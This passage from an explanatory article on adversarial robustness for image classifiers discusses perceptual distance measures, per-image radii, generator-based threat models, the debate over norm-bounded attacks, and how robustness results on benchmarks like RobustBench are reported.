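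Within a sensible range, the same parameters are useful because they measure something that a pixel radius does not. Paterson and colleagues used a proof tool to find the smallest ℓ∞ change and the smallest amount of haze that made each of two small networks fail. On one sign, the first network failed at a smaller ℓ∞ distance than the second (0.002 compared with 0.006) but needed more haze to fail (0.623 compared with 0.525). On another sign, both networks had an ℓ∞ distance of 0.002, but one withstood twice as much haze as the other. These are selected examples from 30 images, so they show that the two measures can disagree but not how often.

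### Learned measures of similarity

Listing every harmless change is impossible, so Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, try to cover them with one learned distance. They use LPIPS, which compares two pictures by the responses they produce inside a neural network. At every position in each layer, the method scales the list of responses to length 1. It then divides each layer by the square root of its number of positions, so that large layers don't dominate, and joins everything into one long list, φ(x). The distance is

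d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂.

The allowed set is still a norm ball, but its centre is a list of network responses instead of a list of pixels.

To check whether LPIPS distance matches human perception, Laidlaw and colleagues collected about 14,000 judgements of 2,800 image pairs. Participants saw an original and an attacked version for one second each, with a quarter of a second between them, and said whether the two were the same. The pairs came from seven kinds of attack at three strengths. The average LPIPS distance for an attack, computed with the AlexNet network, had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of participants who noticed a difference.

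That correlation is between averages, so it shows that LPIPS ranks kinds of attack well. It is much weaker evidence about individual pictures, which are what an attacker searches through. The participants also judged whether pictures looked different but did not name what was in them.

Laidlaw and colleagues then trained networks against attacks limited by LPIPS, a method they call perceptual adversarial training. They tested these networks on 100 ImageNet classes with five attacks that the perceptual training had not used. An image counts as correct in the last column only if the network withstood all five attacks on it.

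| Training | Unattacked | ℓ∞ | ℓ₂ | JPEG | Warping | Recolouring | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 10.8% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 0.5% |
| ℓ₂ | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 56.6% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 12.3% |
| Perceptual, AlexNet distance | 75.7% | 46.8% | 41.0% | 55.9% | 39.0% | 40.8% | 25.5% |
| Perceptual, own distance | 72.6% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 53.0% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 32.5% |

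With the AlexNet distance, perceptual training matched ℓ₂ training almost exactly on unattacked pictures and on the ℓ∞, ℓ₂ and JPEG attacks. It did much better on warping and recolouring, the two semantic attacks in the test. Networks trained specifically against warping or recolouring were even more accurate on their own attack, at 65.3% and 69.3% respectively, but withstood almost none of the others.

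The trained networks were not robust within the perceptual ball itself. The strongest attack reduced the best network to 2.4% accuracy. This attack subtracts a penalty from the model's loss whenever the LPIPS distance exceeds the limit. Training used a faster, weaker version of it, which may partly explain the low accuracy.

A learned distance also makes errors. The ball may contain pictures of another class if the network responds almost identically to pictures that look different to people, and it leaves out harmless changes if the network responds very differently to similar pictures. An attacker can look for a picture that fools both the classifier and the distance network, and Mangal and colleagues conclude that any certificate relying on such a network is unsound. In the last row of the table, the classifier computed its own distance during training, so the set of allowed pictures changed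 as it learned. (For the final tests with perceptual attacks, the researchers used a separate AlexNet.) The lemma by Tramèr and colleagues shows that an error-free distance is no easier to obtain than an error-free classifier.

Laidlaw and colleagues aim to cover only changes that people cannot see, but semantic attacks also include obvious changes, such as a 30-degree rotation or an orange cast. Even an accurate measure of what people notice would therefore not define semantic attacks, because a distance that permitted these changes would have to ignore obvious differences.

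### A separate radius for each image

Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge that the smallest noticeable change may depend on the image, but they use one limit for all images in a test. The distance to the class boundary also varies from image to image, so the usual MNIST radius of 0.3 is too large for some digits and probably safe for others. A developer could avoid this problem by giving each image x its own radius r(x), just below ε*(x).

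The corresponding distance is easier to find for a model. *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis, 2019) presents GeoCert, which computes the largest ball around an image in which a ReLU network's prediction stays constant. Such a network divides image space into flat-sided regions and behaves linearly in each. GeoCert uses this structure to produce a guaranteed radius almost immediately, then keeps enlarging it until it is exact. With moderate time limits, its guaranteed radii were larger than those from earlier methods.

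Let r_f(x) be that radius for a network f that labels x correctly. Comparing it with the human distance separates the two kinds of error:

- **r_f(x) > ε*(x):** The ball contains a picture of another class, and the network gives it the original label. This is an invariance example.
- **r_f(x) < ε*(x):** The network changes its prediction before people would name another class. This is a sensitivity example if people still see the original class, but not if they can no longer name one.

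GeoCert cannot tell a developer which r(x) is safe, however. That requires a lower bound on ε*(x), and GeoCert measures only the network.

Even if we chose the right radius for each image, many semantic attacks would fall outside the ball. The ball around the goldfinch has to be small enough to exclude the pineapple, and the brightened goldfinch is farther from the original than the pineapple is.

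### Limits inside an image generator

Wang, Nepal and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training with Natural Transformation*, put the ball inside a generative model. An encoder E turns a photograph x into a code z = E(x), and a generator G turns codes into pictures. The allowed set is

{ G(z′) : ‖z′ − z‖ ≤ ε }.

A small step in the code can turn a face, change its lighting or open its eyes, which changes thousands of pixels. An attacker can use projected gradient descent as before, adjusting z′ instead of the pixels. Wang and colleagues look for directions in the code that change one attribute at a time, and move only along those that should not matter to the class. They report that training on the resulting pictures improved accuracy and robustness to various real-world distortions in tests on faces and on LSUN, a large collection of photographs of scenes and objects.

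This set contains only pictures that the generator can produce, and even the original photograph may be missing, because G(E(x)) is usually not exactly x. Wang and colleagues describe the reconstructions from earlier methods as far from ideal, especially at high resolution, and combine several codes per photograph to recover more detail. The face generator StyleGAN accepts an extended code of 9,216 numbers (18 lists of 512), far fewer than the 150,528 values in an ImageNet photograph, so most possible pictures have no code. If the generator cannot produce faces lit from below, increasing the radius will not add them to the set.

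A proof would have the same limit. A generator is a network, so a developer could place it in front of the classifier, as Semantify-NN does with a rotation, and certify a ball of codes. The certificate would cover every picture the generator produces from that ball, including any that show the wrong thing.

A larger ε allows more changes of pose and lighting, but at some point it also allows the face to become another person's. Dunn and colleagues used a human labeller to remove pictures whose class had changed. Wang and colleagues describe no such check. They train on altered pictures that change the classifier's prediction, and they give those pictures the original label. If the face in such a picture has become someone else's, the classifier learns a wrong label, just as it does from adversarial training in a pixel ball that is too large.

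## How should robustness results be chosen, read and reported?

Norm-bounded accuracy is still the standard robustness figure because nobody has an exact definition of a harmless change to use instead. It is worth reporting as a measure of stability under small pixel changes, but it is weak evidence of security unless real attackers have to keep their changes within the norm bound. Researchers disagree about how often attackers face that limit.

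### Do real attackers stay inside a norm ball?

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) argues that norm-bounded threat models rarely match real attacks. More than fifty papers on defences had assumed roughly the same rules, under which the attacker receives a random test image and may change it by at most ε in some norm. Gilmer and colleagues instead start from what an attacker has to achieve.

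| What the attacker must do | Example |
|---|---|
| Make a change that nobody can detect | None found |
| Preserve the content of a given image | Altering a pirated boxing broadcast to escape a copyright filter |
| Avoid looking suspicious | Disguising a face to get past a camera and the guards beside it |
| Include certain content | Sending an advertisement as a picture that a spam filter misses |
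| Nothing in particular | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

The second row comes closest to semantic attacks. People watching a pirated match will put up with cropping or a wide border, so the attacker has no reason to keep the change small. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign doesn't need a small change either, because they can knock the sign over.

Gilmer and colleagues attacked an MNIST model that had been adversarially trained at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3 and that nobody had yet broken within that radius. They changed only the background, meaning pixels more than two steps away from any pixel brighter than 0.7. The digit stayed legible, but the model's accuracy fell to 0%. In a cruder attack, they drew a line across the digit at a random angle and typically needed six tries to find an error. A larger training radius would not have solved the problem,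 because a ball big enough to contain the altered images would also contain images of other digits.

An attacker may not need to alter any images. They can submit ordinary ones until the model gets one wrong, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. On RobustBench, the leading CIFAR-10 model mislabels 6.32% of unattacked images and an undefended one mislabels 5.22%. The attacker would need about 16 images on average against the leading model and 19 against the undefended one, so the defence makes this attack slightly easier.

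Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagrees with part of this argument. He thinks developers should weigh the two kinds of accuracy by how often they expect an attacker to appear. Suppose a share p of incoming images comes from an attacker who stays within 8/255. The leading model has 93.68% accuracy without an attack and 73.71% under attack, compared with 94.78% and 0% for the undefended model. They are equally accurate overall when

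p = (94.78 − 93.68) / (94.78 − 93.68 + 73.71) ≈ 1.5%.

If attacks are more common than that, the defended model is the better choice. But this calculation holds only if the attacker stays within the limit. For an attacker who recolours pictures, we would have to replace 73.71% and 0% with each model's accuracy under recolouring.

### The case for a minimal requirement

Mangal and colleagues accept that real attackers are not bound by a norm, but still call norm-bounded robustness a minimal requirement. This follows if the attacker can make every change in the ball B as well as other changes. Let S be the full set of changes available to the attacker. If S contains B, then

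robust accuracy on S ≤ robust accuracy on B,

because the attacker can always use the most damaging change in B. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, likewise think that a model that fails against norm-bounded attacks will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones. They add that success against norm-bounded attacks does not imply success against the others. A norm-bounded score can therefore put a ceiling on accuracy against a more capable attacker, but never a floor.

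The upper bound can fail when S does not contain B. An attacker who can only tilt a camera or put a sticker on a sign cannot make most of the changes in the ball. An attacker who has to preserve the content may also be unable to make some of them, because some images in the ball may show another class.

For the leading CIFAR-10 model, we can adjust the ceiling. AutoAttack left the model with 2,629 errors, and in a small labelling study 1,902 of those attacked images still showed their original class. An attacker who controls every pixel but must preserve the content could use at least those 1,902. By these labels, the model's accuracy against such an attacker is at most

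(10,000 − 1,902) / 10,000 ≈ 81.0%.

Mangal and colleagues also call norm-bounded robustness the basis for other guarantees. Some of the rotation proofs support this because they cover a range of angles with hundreds of small pixel balls. Mangal and colleagues further argue that general similarity of meaning cannot be specified formally. This is plausible but unproven, and it doesn't apply to named changes such as rotation, which have exact definitions.

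Mangal and colleagues have less direct evidence that robustness makes whole systems safer. They cite studies of camera-guided systems in which more accurate vision models allowed stronger safety proofs, and models tended to be more accurate on images where they were locally robust. This link between robustness and accuracy is a correlation, and they say that the effect of a robust model on the larger system is relatively unexplored.

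Gilmer and colleagues have good evidence that many attackers make large, obvious changes, since pirates and spammers already do. Their evidence that no attacker needs an undetectable change is weaker, because their search for examples ended in 2018 and they describe their scenarios as sketches. They also write that defences trained on norm balls seem not to generalise to other attacks. Later experiments on ImageNet contradict this as a general claim, since such training helped against snow and warping.

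Much of the disagreement is about what norm-bounded results are for. Gilmer and colleagues object to presenting them as security, while Mangal and colleagues defend them as a subject for research. A developer can therefore choose a test by how the result will be used. A filter for banned pictures needs tests with the crops, borders and recolouring that uploaders would try. A norm ball is suitable for comparing a model's perception with people's if people give the same answer for every image in it.

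### Describing the norm ball

A report should state the norm, the radius, the range of pixel values and the image resolution. Without them, readers may compare scores from different tests. For example, *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) trains several WideResNet-70-16 networks, and their scores vary with the test. On CIFAR-10, RobustBench, by Croce and colleagues, lists robust accuracies of 70.69% for an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 and 84.97% for an ℓ₂ radius of 0.5. On CIFAR-100, it lists 42.66%.

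Resolution matters especially for ℓ₂. If we double a picture's width and height by repeating every pixel, a change to one value becomes the same change to four values, so its ℓ₂ norm doubles while its ℓ∞ norm stays the same. An ℓ₂ radius of 3.0 at 448 by 448 pixels therefore allows as much visible change of this kind as a radius of 1.5 at 224 by 224.

The report should also justify the assumption that human labels stay the same at that radius. Otherwise, readers will assume that every changed prediction is a mistake and every unchanged one is correct. Human labels for images that someone deliberately tried to move into another class are good evidence. Distances between the photographs in a dataset are poor evidence, because an attacker can make images that nobody collected.

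Accuracy at one radius is a poor guide to accuracy at others. For example, an MNIST network trained at a radius of 0.2 had 6% robust accuracy at 0.3. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting the attack's success rate against the radius and extending the plot until the attack succeeds on every image. Starting the curve at zero also shows the accuracy on unattacked images.

The large-radius end of the robust accuracy curve can show that an attack is too weak. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5, an attacker can turn every picture into the same uniform grey. A model can give this grey picture only one class, so its true robust accuracy on ten equally common classes is at most 10%. If the measured accuracy is still 30% at that radius, the attack is too weak. A low score there doesn't indicate a bad model, though, so the plot should mark the radius at which people begin to see other classes.

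### Checking both kinds of error

People should label a random sample of the images that fooled the model, so that readers don't count a reasonable answer to an altered picture as an error. The labellers need a "no class" option, and a separate group should label the unattacked versions to show which pictures were unclear before the attack.

A small sample is enough for a rough estimate. In the CIFAR-10 labelling study, 727 of the 2,629 attacked images, or about 28%, were invalid. A random sample of 100 of these images would have estimated that share to within about nine percentage points, with 95% confidence. Sampling from all 10,000 test images would be less efficient, because most withstood the attack.

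This check cannot find invariance errors, which need a separate test on images deliberately altered to belong to a new class. The report should give the error rate on that test beside the robust accuracy. Otherwise, a model can look better simply because it responds to fewer changes in the image, as the certified MNIST model did.

If an editor tries to change 100 digits and people see a new digit in 40 of them, the denominator of the invariance error rate should be 40. Including the 60 failed edits would make the model look better, because the old label is still correct for most of them.

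### Testing semantic attacks by name

A norm-bounded score does not measure robustness to rotation or recolouring, so each needs its own test. The report should name the changes, give their limits and include an undefended model's accuracy. For example, Croce and colleagues tested models on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with fog at the highest severity. An undefended model labelled 74.4% correctly, while three models trained for ℓ∞ robustness labelled 22.0%, 31.1% and 38.8% correctly. Adversarial training does improve average accuracy across all the corruptions in the collection that includes fog, so a report that gave only the average would hide the failure in fog.

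A model may do well on a particular type of image change only because it saw that type in training. Gilmer and colleagues suggest keeping some families of changes out of training and using them only for testing. They consider this more reliable than searching for the worst image in a norm ball, but still limited because a real attacker may use a change that wasn't tested.

When a report combines results from several attacks, an image should count as a success only if the model withstood all of them. Carlini and colleagues recommend this image-by-image count. If rotation fools a model on 20% of images and recolouring fools it on 30%, the model withstands both on between 50% and 70% of images, depending on how much the two sets overlap. Reporting only the result for recolouring, which fools the model more often, would give 70% regardless of the overlap.

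The word "robust" should always come with the changes that were tested, as in "robust to rotations of up to 10 degrees". Otherwise, readers may assume the model is protected against changes that nobody tested. Carlini and colleagues apply the same principle to attackers. If a developer claims robustness only to ℓ₂ changes of up to 1.5, an attack outside that limit doesn't disprove the claim, although it may show that the defence has little practical use.

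### Rewriting a headline

Take the headline "73.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10". A reader could easily conclude that the model resists about 74% of attacks, but the percentage counts images. The headline also leaves out the size of the allowed changes. A more accurate version would be:

> AutoAttack failed to fool the model on 73.71% of CIFAR-10 test images when it could change each pixel value by up to 8/255.

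The text below it should add what readers need to interpret the number:

> The test used 10,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The model labelled 93.68% correctly without an attack and 73.71% under attack, though other attacks within the same limit might lower the second figure. In a small labelling study, 727 of the 2,629 attacked images that the model got wrong no longer clearly showed their original class. The test did not cover rotation, recolouring or other semantic attacks, or measure how often the model misses a real change of class.

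"Failed to fool" is a deliberately weaker claim than "cannot be fooled". The invalid images stay in the calculation, so the score remains comparable with others on the leaderboard.

### What researchers currently require

The guide by Carlini and colleagues covers some of these rules. It lists several potentially severe flaws in an evaluation: not describing the attacker, not justifying the norm limit, not reporting accuracy on unattacked images, and not showing a curve of accuracy across radii. It also recommends testing defences meant to work generally on rotations, shifts and common corruptions. Its checklist has no item for human labels or invariance errors. Carlini and colleagues warn against following the checklist mechanically and say its items are neither necessary nor sufficient for a complete evaluation.

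RobustBench has stricter conditions for entry but asks for less information. Croce and colleagues accept only models that

1. generally have non-zero gradients with respect to the input,
2. give the same output every time for the same input, and
3. do not run an optimisation procedure while classifying.

Models that break these conditions often make gradient-based attacks harder without being much more robust. The second condition also excludes randomised smoothing, even though smoothing provides valid guarantees.

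| Information | Carlini and colleagues' guide | RobustBench |
|---|---|---|
| Norm and radius | State and justify | Fixed for each list |
| Accuracy on unattacked images | Yes | Yes |
| Range of radii | Yes | One radius per list |
| Human labels for attacked images | No | No |
| Invariance errors | No | No |
| Changes outside the ball | Rotations, shifts and corruptions for general defences | Separate lists for corruptions |

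RobustBench's maintainers add a note when a model uses a radius of 0.031 instead of 8/255, a difference of about a tenth of a brightness step. But the list has no column for whether people still see the original class at either radius. Early on, the maintainers planned to add sets of changes beyond norm balls. The corruption lists partly do this, but they use fixed corruptions such as fog instead of an attacker who adapts to the model.

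The 73.71% model, by Bartoldson and colleagues, still led the CIFAR-10 list for 8/255 in April 2026. The second model scored higher under AutoAttack, at 75.28%, but attacks adapted to its defence reduced its accuracy to 73.10%. RobustBench ranks models by the lowest accuracy found by any accepted evaluation, so the lower figure placed it second. For ImageNet, a newer model may since have overtaken the 59.68% on the 2025 list.

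Some recent papers call for label checks. Bartoldson and colleagues want new attacks that produce only images consistent with the original label. In the 2025 SCOOTER study, an attack counts as successful only if the human label stays the same, but the main experiment did not test for this.

A leaderboard could add an invariance test more easily than a check of every attacked image. People would have to label new attacked images for each entry, but an invariance test could reuse one labelled set for every model, as Tramèr and colleagues did with digits. Someone would first have to alter the photographs and have people label them.
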